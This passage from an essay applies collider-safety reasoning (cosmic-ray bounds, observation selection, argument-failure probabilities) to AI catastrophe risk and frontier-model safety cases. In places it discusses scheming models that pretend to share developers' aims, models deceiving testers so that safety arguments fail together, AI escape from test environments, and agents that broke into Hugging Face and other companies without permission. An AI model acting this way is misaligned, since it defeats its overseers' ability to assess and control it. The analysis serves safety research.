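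The endorsement isn't independent. Tegmark helped plan the document and coordinate its writing, and two of his co-authors, Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, are among its contributors. But the contributors also include staff of the companies that Tegmark wants to do the calculation. The document supports research into how to do it. The contributors left out AI policy, so the document doesn't address Tegmark's demand that companies calculate the probability of losing control before they release a superintelligence.

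## Could any natural evidence bound AI risk as cosmic rays bounded collider risk?

Physicists could put an upper limit on the risk from a collider without working out how a disaster would unfold. They estimated how often cosmic rays had already caused the same kind of collision. If cosmic rays have caused an enormous number of these collisions and the Moon and the stars are still there, a machine that makes far fewer is unlikely to destroy the Earth. The result is a natural-experiment bound, an upper limit on a risk based on what has already happened in nature. Such a bound would help AI developers, because nobody has a theory from which to calculate the chance of losing control of AI.

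### The cosmic-ray argument

Ellis and colleagues estimated how often cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei, had already produced collisions as energetic as the LHC's. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary one needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electron volts to match a head-on collision at the LHC. A given square centimetre of the Earth receives a ray that energetic only about once every 600,000 years, but more than 3 × 10²² of them have struck the whole Earth in its 4.5 billion years. Each of the LHC's two main detectors should see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth. The figure is a billion for the Sun and 10³¹ for the visible universe.

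Ellis and colleagues could also say that their method would apply to exotic dangers that people might raise later, whereas the Los Alamos calculation covered only a few nuclear reactions.

### The bounds for RHIC

Jaffe and colleagues quantified the argument for RHIC, which they expected to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. They estimated that iron nuclei had collided at comparable energies about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing the first number by the second gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. Heavy nuclei like gold are much rarer in space, so counting only their collisions weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

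Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon to bound the risk from strangelets, because it has no atmosphere and plenty of iron on its surface. Iron nuclei from space have hit lunar iron about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. They assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon would be a million times less likely to survive slowing down than one made at RHIC. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² trials and a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the risk. But the 10²⁸ figure is for collisions at the lower energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Far fewer natural collisions have occurred at RHIC's energy, and fewer still have involved gold.

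In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), the CERN theorists whose bound Kent criticised, used stars instead. They explain that strangelets made in open space would end up in the gas that forms stars and later make those stars explode. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding many more. The chance of a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years.

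| Feared event | Natural record | Collisions counted as equivalent | Upper bound over ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | Visible universe | Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Vacuum decay | Visible universe | Gold on gold, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Strangelet | Moon | Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Jaffe and colleagues |
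| Strangelet | Moon | Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Strangelet | Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Strangelet | Moon | Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Strangelet | Supernova rate | Lead or gold, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Dar and colleagues |
| Strangelet | Brightness of galaxies, if stars die very slowly | Lead or gold, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Dar and colleagues |

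The powers of ten are easy to get wrong here. Kent explains that the first version of the Brookhaven report gave lunar bounds ten times weaker than these. The 10⁻¹⁹ figure applies to one collision, not to the machine's whole life.

All four lunar bounds rest on the fact that the Moon is undamaged, but they range from two in 100 billion to no bound at all, depending on which natural collisions a physicist accepts as equivalent to RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues took the strongest bound very seriously because they thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold and lower energies were more likely to make strangelets. A critic who accepted only gold collisions at RHIC's own energy would get no bound from the Moon.

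### Fast products and slow ones

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the particles it makes usually keep moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a new particle may come out almost at rest. Dar and colleagues saw that this difference might weaken the safety argument from cosmic rays. A fast strangelet would almost certainly break up against other nuclei before it stopped, while one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving. The Moon might be intact only because every strangelet made there broke up, and RHIC might be the first machine to make slow ones.

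They closed the loophole by looking for a natural collider. Cosmic rays occasionally collide with each other nearly head-on at nearly equal energies, and the products are slow. These collisions are extremely rare, but a galaxy is huge and has had ten billion years to accumulate them, which is why the argument uses stars.

The star argument also has a gap. If a strangelet lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, one made in space would decay harmlessly, while one made at RHIC could still reach ordinary matter. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined this and other ways the bounds might fail. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They thought those assumptions contrived, and noted that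 a gap in a bound doesn't make a strangelet more likely. They could also rely on theory, which Kent's objections didn't affect. Ellis and colleagues report later measurements that supported the Moon argument, showing that particles at RHIC came out with a spread of speeds at least as broad as it had assumed.

Black holes raised the same difficulty at the LHC. A stable black hole with an electric charge would slow down in matter and stop inside the Earth or, if it was heavier, the Sun. A neutral one would interact only through gravity and could pass through both. Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore considered much denser targets in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. A white dwarf, the remnant of a dead star, has roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is even denser.

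Giddings and Mangano had to show that any black hole capable of destroying the Earth would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to destroy it before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed those white dwarfs. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left. Wherever they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

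The choice of stars also mattered, because a strong magnetic field reduces the energy of cosmic rays before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed individual white dwarfs with weak fields and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Because neutron stars have strong fields, Giddings and Mangano considered ones with a companion. Cosmic rays would hit the companion, and a neutral black hole made there could travel into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field.

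### Records that only survivors can read

Suppose there are 1,024 inhabited planets, and each has a 50% chance of destruction every million years. After ten million years about one is left, and its inhabitants have a perfect safety record. That record is worthless as evidence because nobody on the other planets is around to report a different one, an effect called observation selection. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that we may expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday that would have prevented us from existing.

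In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied the point to the collider debate. They argued that the Earth's survival doesn't rule out the possibility that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that we have been lucky. Decayed vacuum would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it approaching and survive to report it. The most impressive bound in the table, 2 × 10⁻³⁶, therefore has the weakest record behind it.

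Evidence from white dwarfs and supernovae doesn't have this problem, because people would still be alive to notice distant stars vanishing or exploding. Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument from the planets, since Mercury to Neptune have all lasted 4.6 billion years without collapsing into black holes or strange matter. Their argument would not rule out a disaster that always destroyed the Earth too, for instance because a collapsing planet threw out more of the same dangerous particles.

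Tegmark and Bostrom bounded the risk of vacuum decay using the date the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and later than many habitable planets. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would have survived that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the rate at which habitable planets form at time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until then if catastrophes come once every τ years on average. The Earth's late formation then implies, with 99.9% confidence, that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They assumed that natural events are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to set off such a disaster, which puts the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

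Kent disputed this in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If planets face a constant risk from then on, one that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer anything about the risk from when the Earth formed. He also objected to the factor of 1,000, because it is only ten under the most conservative assumptions in the Brookhaven report.

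The first objection holds for most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, but it is much weaker against vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not a planet had formed there. The longer version of their paper uses the Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay. The figure of 10⁻¹² is still poorly supported because of Kent's second objection.

### Looking for a natural experiment in AI

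The collider bounds worked, to the extent they did, because three conditions held. The same process, or one close enough for physicists to argue about the difference, had already occurred in nature. It had occurred there far more often than it would in the collider. And if it had caused a catastrophe, there would have been evidence that living people could see.

Nothing in nature trains a large neural network, so AI has no direct equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Other civilisations may have built advanced AI, and if it tended to destroy its makers and spread through space, astronomers might expect to see signs of it. They have found none. Tegmark and Bostrom include "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" among the dangers their bound covers, but the bound only limits how often machines from elsewhere arrive and kill everyone. They say that their bounds don't generally apply to disasters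 of human origin, such as those that become possible only with a new technology. Colliders are an exception because cosmic rays cause the same kind of collisions without any technology.

Seeing no trace of such AI in the sky can limit only the number of civilisations that have built it multiplied by the chance that it then spread visibly. If no civilisation has built it, that chance could be anything. An AI might also destroy its makers without spreading any further, and no telescope would find it. And if the machines spread at nearly the speed of light and killed everyone they reached, living astronomers would hardly ever see them, the same problem that arises with vacuum decay.

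The evolution of human intelligence is a closer analogy. The world survived the appearance of a species that could out-think all the others, but that is one trial, and a single success can only rule out a failure rate above 95%. Natural selection also works very differently from training. Worse, any evidence the case provides is not reassuring, because humans were the more intelligent species. People facing a more intelligent AI would be in the position of the other animals, many of which humans have hunted to extinction, or of the Neanderthals, who died out for reasons that scientists still dispute.

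States and corporations make a better candidate because there have been so many of them. They can do things that no individual can, they pursue goals for generations, and they sometimes act against the interests of the people they affect. None has ended humanity. But states have killed tens of millions of people in wars and famines, so their record can't support a low bound on the risk of mass death. It is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction or loss of control, because states and corporations are made of people. Soldiers can refuse orders, employees can leak documents or strike, and an organisation that killed everyone would have nobody left to run it. The comparison fails for the kind of AI system people fear, one that could do the work without people and so would not face these limits.

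### Counting years without a catastrophe

The remaining evidence is AI's own record. People have used general-purpose models on a large scale since late 2022 without mass death or permanent loss of control. If such a record consists of n independent trials, each with the same chance p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls below 5% once np exceeds about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to three in a million, Compton's reported limit, takes a million trials without a failure.

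Whether AI developers have a million trials depends on what they count. The numbers of releases and conversations here are round figures for illustration.

| What counts as a trial | Trials without catastrophe | 95% upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| A year of general use | 4 | 53% |
| The release of a frontier model | 100 | 3% |
| A conversation | 1 billion | 3 in a billion |

The first row uses the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut is too inaccurate for four trials. At 100 a year, the industry would need 10,000 years to reach a million releases.

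A developer who releases a model is deciding about all the conversations people will have with it, so it needs a bound on their total risk, not the much lower bound for a single conversation. After n safe conversations, the bound on the total risk from the next m is about 3m/n, provided that m is much smaller than n. If next year brings as many conversations as the whole record so far, the bound is 95%, which is too high to be useful. To bound next year's total risk at three in a million, the industry would need a clean record containing a million times as many conversations as it expects next year.

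On the most favourable assumptions, cosmic rays have put the Moon through 50 billion times as many trials as RHIC would run. (Jaffe and colleagues in effect bounded the risk per trial at 1/n, instead of 3/n, after n trials without a catastrophe, which makes little difference at that scale.) AI has no such stock of earlier trials, and because its use is growing, its past record is always small compared with what comes next.

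### Why the trials don't add up

Even these weak bounds assume that the trials are independent. Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. A billion conversations about recipes and homework provide very little evidence about a model that would misbehave only if it controlled other computers and detected no monitoring. Failures may also occur together, as when the swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face. The number of trials in the formula should therefore be closer to the number of distinct models and situations than to the number of conversations.

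The trials also differ from one another, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones and giving them more tools and longer tasks. Physicists faced a similar problem when they assessed RHIC. A CERN experiment called NA50 had already fired lead nuclei at a lead target, producing as many collisions as RHIC would in 100 years, and the Earth had survived. Dar and colleagues didn't treat this as proof of safety, because NA50 had a lower energy and a stationary target. Even if its collisions had been identical to RHIC's, the same statistics would only have bounded the risk from ten years of RHIC at about 26%.

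They also calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC, which would collide heavy nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. For that machine they recommended finding better limits, or arguments that relied more on theory. Collisions at the LHC's energy do occur naturally, though less often than at RHIC's. But nobody has tried the next generation of AI models, and as far as anyone knows nothing in nature resembles them.

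### What a clean record is worth

The best argument for treating the record as evidence is that it should change the minds of people who expected disaster by now, including anyone who predicted catastrophe from the models of 2023. Suppose that in late 2022 someone gave equal probability to two views: that general use of AI carried a 20% risk of mass death each year, and that it carried almost none. Four years without mass death have a probability of 41% on the first view and nearly 100% on the second. That person should now give the first view a probability of 29%, down from 50%.

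But if the alarming view had put the risk at 1% a year, the probability of that view being right would have fallen only from 50% to 49%. A risk of 1% a year is roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate spread evenly over a decade. People who give such estimates mostly expect the danger to come later, from more capable systems, so a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against their estimates.

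Smaller disasters offer some further evidence. Survivors can see an accident that kills thousands, so observation selection doesn't hide it. If small AI disasters are more common than extinction and have the same causes, their absence is a reason to think extinction is less likely too. Engineers use near misses this way, and the approach is sensible for misuse and clumsy accidents. It works less well for loss of control, because an AI capable of planning a takeover might cause no trouble until it expected to succeed.

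A developer can also argue from continuity. Jaffe and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics wouldn't "suddenly break down in bizarre ways" in conditions only slightly different from familiar ones. Someone who releases a minor update to an old model can make a similar argument, and will usually be right. But the physicists could use a theory to work out which differences between RHIC and earlier machines mattered, and developers have no such theory.

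The record is most useful for a model that stays the same, such as one whose weights anyone can download. Even then, a year of wide use without a catastrophe only bounds the risk from another month of the same use at about 22%. The bounds are much tighter for common, recoverable failures, such as an AI agent deleting a user's files. If a model completes 30,000 varied tasks without deleting a user's files, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than one in 10,000 similar tasks.

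## How likely is it that a safety argument is itself wrong?

Every bound in the collider reports, and every judgment that an AI model is safe to release, rests on an argument that could contain a mistake. When physicists give a collider a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, they mean one in a billion if their reasoning is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that experts make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments, so the chance of a mistake can matter much more than the probability they report.

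### From claimed risk to total risk

A safety argument is either sound or unsound, and a catastrophe is possible either way. To get the total risk, multiply the risk in each case by the chance of that case, and add the results:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

Write r for the claimed risk, f for the chance of argument failure, and u for the risk if the argument fails. Then:

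total risk = r(1 − f) + uf = r + f(u − r)

The possibility of a mistake therefore changes the claimed risk by f(u − r), which is almost exactly uf when r is tiny. The total risk can't fall below uf, however small the claimed risk is.

Suppose a laboratory claims that its experiment has a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that its argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the chance of disaster is 1% if it is wrong. The possibility that the argument is right adds 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is wrong adds 100 in a million. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed risk. If the physicists refined their calculation until the claimed risk was one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1%.

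Suppose an AI developer claims a 2% chance that its model will cause human extinction, but there is a 10% chance that the argument for this figure is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then 2.8%, made up of 1.8% from the case where the argument is sound (90% of 2%) and 1% from the case where it isn't (10% of 10%). This is only 1.4 times the claimed risk, even though the developer's argument is ten times as likely to fail as the laboratory's and the risk if it fails is ten times as high.

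| Claimed risk | Chance the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Total risk | Total as a multiple of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 1.99% | Just under 1 |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.4 |

The correction to the AI claim is proportionally small, but it adds 0.8 percentage points, or about 66 million expected deaths, 80 times as much as the correction to the collider claim. Even so, a developer willing to release a model at a 2% risk probably wouldn't change its mind at 2.8%, whereas a laboratory that accepts a risk of one in a million might well refuse one in 10,000.

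Extra uncertainty can also lower an estimate, as it does slightly in the third row of the table. Ord and his co-authors accept this, but reply that when the estimated risk from an argument is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty, such as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and applies to claims of impossibility. Bethe put r at zero when he wrote that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible", but anyone who thinks he might have been mistaken still has to consider uf.

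### Three ways to be wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets, and then does the calculations. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for many purposes, even though Einstein's is better.

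chance the argument is sound = chance the theory is adequate × chance the model is adequate, given the theory × chance the calculation is correct

If we are 99.9% confident in the theory, 99% in the model and 99.9% in the calculation, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. Most of the 1.2% chance that it is flawed comes from the model, so checking the calculation again would hardly help.

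All three kinds of failure have happened before. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat underground. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

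The Castle Bravo bomb test released 15 megatons instead of about 6 because the model was wrong. The designers understood the relevant physics but left out most of what lithium-7 would contribute. They made this error in a mature science, in a test that everyone knew was dangerous. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was almost twice the upper limit. A cautious range protects against wrong values in a model, but not against leaving something out.

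Castle Bravo also suggests how wide a safety margin has to be. An error of the same size, a factor of 2.5, would have made little difference to the ignition calculation at 3 MeV, where the reaction fell short by a factor of 60. It would have exceeded the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report, 1.6, although that factor applied only at temperatures no bomb could reach.

An AI developer has very little theory to rely on, so its safety argument depends mostly on a model, meaning here a set of assumptions about how tests relate to real use. If the developer wrongly assumes that an AI system behaves the same way in a test as in real use, scoring the test more carefully will not correct the mistake.

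### How often arguments fail

Nobody has a record of how many safety arguments turned out to be wrong, so Ord and colleagues looked at science in general. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found in 2007 that journals had retracted about six in 100,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would rise to between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Ord and colleagues infer that f is probably above one in 1,000, because an argument can also have a serious flaw that nobody notices.

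People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. People who assess catastrophic risks probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt they do better by many orders of magnitude and suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

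These figures are only a rough guide. Biomedical papers differ from collider reports, more than a third of retractions result from misconduct, and most of the errors in that 11% were rounding or copying slips that may not have affected any conclusion. The estimate of one in 1,000 is still useful because a much lower estimate is hard to defend. Someone who puts f at one in a million has to believe that only one in a million equally careful arguments would be flawed.

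AI safety cases are only a few years old, so reviewers don't yet have a comparable record of how often the arguments in them fail. There is no reason to expect these arguments to fail less often than those in established sciences.

### The colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the reports on RHIC and the LHC. Dar and colleagues had argued that the strangelet risk at RHIC was at most two in a billion per year, and Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one. The possibility of error would then add more risk than the bound itself unless the yearly risk, if the argument was wrong, was below about one in 1.5 million.

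Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case was flawed because the reviewers had ignored observation selection. They offered a new argument and still concluded that the risk was very low, though Kent then disputed that argument. An argument can therefore fail while its conclusion is true, so u is usually well below 100%. The episode raises the estimate of f for collider reports much more than the estimate of the danger.

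Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk of disaster from the LHC would have to be if the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk could be no more than about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the risk of disaster if it failed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a risk that low without a substantive argument. They concluded that the safety report alone was not enough reason to proceed, and wanted a group from several disciplines to estimate both probabilities and decide how many expected deaths were acceptable.

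Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give u, and a physicist could reasonably put it far below 0.15%. Even if the report contained an error, a dangerous black hole would still require extra dimensions of the right kind and for Hawking radiation to fail. But that is a further argument for safety, which could also be wrong, and they were asking someone to set it out.

They argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Because a falling pencil has no plausible way of causing such a disaster, they consider the world just as likely to end if you hold on to it, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are an intermediate case, because physicists had described ways in which they might cause a disaster, though unlikely ones.

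They also considered that they might be wrong themselves. In the first row of the table, their method raises the risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the original claim.

For AI, u is roughly the risk that someone would assign to a model with no safety case. People disagree enormously about this risk, but few would put it as low as a physicist would for a collider, since AI agents have already broken into companies without permission. If u for extinction is 10%, a developer could stay below Compton's limit only if its argument had less than a one in 33,000 chance of failing.

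### Seven components at 99.3%

A safety case for a frontier model contains many claims, and an error in any of them may undermine it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence part of such a case deserves. They chose an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause a particular harm. Its main claim was that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

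They took a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. Two methods gave about the same answer:

- Adding up the doubts: 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%.
- Multiplying the confidences: 0.993⁷ = 95.2%.

If confidence in each component is 95%, confidence in the fragment is only 70%. In a longer case with 70 components, even 99.3% confidence in each would give only 61% confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% for any component that depends on a judgment about the future.

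A developer that is 95% sure of its safety case accepts less than a 5% risk of catastrophe, because the model may be harmless even if the case is wrong. The risk is the 5% chance that the case is wrong (f) multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is (u). If a developer were 95% sure that its model could not cause human extinction, and the risk of extinction were 1% if that argument failed, the total risk would be one in 2,000, about 170 times Compton's limit.

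Someone also has to estimate the confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues propose a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. Their version uses AI models in place of the experts. Other people can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, which is harder with a panel of humans. But models trained on much the same text may share a blind spot, and would then produce the same wrong number every time.

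The standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since written extensively about how to prepare them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the engineers' method.

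Feakins and colleagues object above all that AI safety cases come too late. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. Under that approach, a model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

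For AI, such decisions might include changing how a model learns so that it is less able to help with biological weapons. Before building a new kind of network, a developer could also ask whether it will make the model's reasoning harder to monitor, as happened with OpenAI's Astra.

In the formula, more testing mainly lowers f, while safer design lowers u. Suppose a developer's tests fail to reveal that a model can help someone make a weapon. That mistake is less likely to lead to disaster if the developer kept the most dangerous material out of the training data.

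Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of some AI safety cases. The published template that Barrett and colleagues used goes from the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" to the evidence with no argument connecting them. Multiplying percentages can't reveal this kind of gap, because nobody assigns a percentage to a missing step.

They warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They credit AI researchers with rigorous tests and don't accuse them of intending this. But their remedy, adopting the aerospace engineers' process, would not by itself give AI developers the engineers' confidence. The engineers understand fairly well how a design decision affects the safety of an engine, while AI developers know much less about how a training decision affects a model.

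### Will the cases be ready in time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different complaint, which is that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe encourages them to look for reasons to believe it is. He thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to the safety cases AI researchers have written and not to the method. That is a fair defense of the method, but a company that writes a safety case because it wants to release a model still has the incentive Greenblatt describes.

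Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce strong enough cases. In early 2025 he gave developers less than a 20% chance of having high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. By high assurance he meant something like a total existential risk below 0.25% over the life of the company, a threshold more than 800 times Compton's limit.

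Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. Developers would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments, and they would have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even if all the evidence on scheming looked good, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of its probability only to about 3%. To reach 0.25%, developers would then need separate evidence that reduces the risk by another factor of about 13.

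These numbers are one researcher's judgment, and they assume a short timetable. Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety work, as Greenblatt acknowledges, but developers would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging it.

### Could an AI safety case match the Trinity calculation?

In a discussion on *Buck's Shortform* (2019), researcher Buck Shlegeris's page on the AI Alignment Forum, one commenter doubted that any AI safety case would ever be as reliable as the calculation that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. Citing Ord and colleagues, the commenter expected errors of method alone to give any AI safety case a significant chance of being wrong. Companies would then have to justify a release partly by its benefits, because the safety case could not show that the risk was low enough.

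The commenter was probably William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years. An account called William_S took part in the discussion, and Saunders makes nearly the same argument in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, which ranks the kinds of evidence that a dangerous technology is safe. Mathematical proof comes first, followed by a solid theory that allows precise estimates, which nuclear physicists could have and AI developers probably can't. Below that are a safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with tests, and then tests that look for danger and find none. Arguments that no outsider has examined are near the bottom, just above "vibes".

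Saunders could imagine approving the Trinity test on the evidence the physicists had, but thinks a one in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. Where a risk remains, he wants the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, to allow for mistakes in the calculation.

He is probably right about the most capable models, but "ever" is too strong for weak ones. A model that can barely write a working program is not going to take control of the world's computers, and an argument that it won't may be as reliable as the Trinity calculation at Los Alamos. That calculation wasn't perfect either, as its authors admitted. Another participant in the discussion objected that AI safety cases are weak because of what researchers don't yet know, and that alignment research exists to change this.

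Shlegeris had opened the discussion with a separate worry, that an AI model or its user may be actively trying to defeat the safeguards, whereas safety engineers mostly deal with complicated machines that fail by accident. Such an adversary makes u much higher. If the argument about strangelets contained a mistake, nothing in the collider was searching for it, and it would most likely have done no harm. A hostile user who finds a mistake in a developer's safety case can exploit it repeatedly and tell others.

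### Reducing the chance of failure

One remedy is to have several independent arguments for the same claim. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this with black holes at the LHC. Giddings and Mangano first argued that such black holes would decay. They then argued that any stable ones should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left some inside the Earth. They needed the evidence from dense stars only if both arguments failed, so the Earth would be in danger only if all three did.

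The same approach would make the target that Barrett and colleagues calculated much easier to reach. If a developer has two independent arguments, either of which would be enough, each needs only a 78% chance of being sound to give a 95% chance that at least one is. If each argument has seven components, the confidence required in each component falls from 99.3% to about 96.5%.

But the arguments have to be independent, and for AI they may not be. A developer might argue both that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that it could be trusted not to use the ability if it had it. A model that deceived its testers could make both arguments fail at once. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing, and half of that comes from deception that would defeat both, the chance that both fail is about 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Adding a third argument with the same weakness wouldn't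 bring the chance that all three fail below 5%.

Another remedy, which Barrett and colleagues recommend, is for developers to bring in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument. Ord and colleagues suggest one team that tries to assess the risk objectively and another that tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other in turn. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

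Challenging a safety argument helps more when the challengers are good at finding flaws. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. If challengers who would find four flaws out of five find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. If they would find only one in five, it falls to about 8%. The collider assessments support using outside challengers, because Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found faults in the Brookhaven reasoning without belonging to the laboratory's committee. But their criticisms came after the collider had been approved. An AI developer needs such criticism before release, from people with enough access to the model and no stake in the outcome.

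A developer can also make a more modest claim, which is easier to support. Barrett and colleagues contrast claiming that a model poses no cyber risk with claiming that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its model poses no risk of causing mass death, and the risk is 10% if that argument fails. The total risk is 2%. If the developer could instead be 95% sure that the risk is at most 1%, with the same 10% risk if the argument fails, the total would be at most 1.45%, even though the claim sounds less reassuring.

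In *Buck's Shortform*, Shlegeris suggests a target of this kind for loss of control: a cautious developer would want less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% if the AI tries hard to escape. Researchers can investigate the 5% figure more directly than the 1% by telling a model to try to escape from a test environment and counting how often it succeeds.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes error rates in its safety argument for a system trained through debates in which a judge rewards the better answer. The developer must show that training has come close to a stable solution, that the system then makes mistakes in no more than a set fraction of cases, and that this fraction stays below a limit as training continues during use. The argument also assumes that human judges reliably reward correct answers. If that assumption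 is wrong, the error rate is wrong too, and stating it as a precise percentage does not reduce f.

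## What can a one-time experiment teach about risk that builds up during use?

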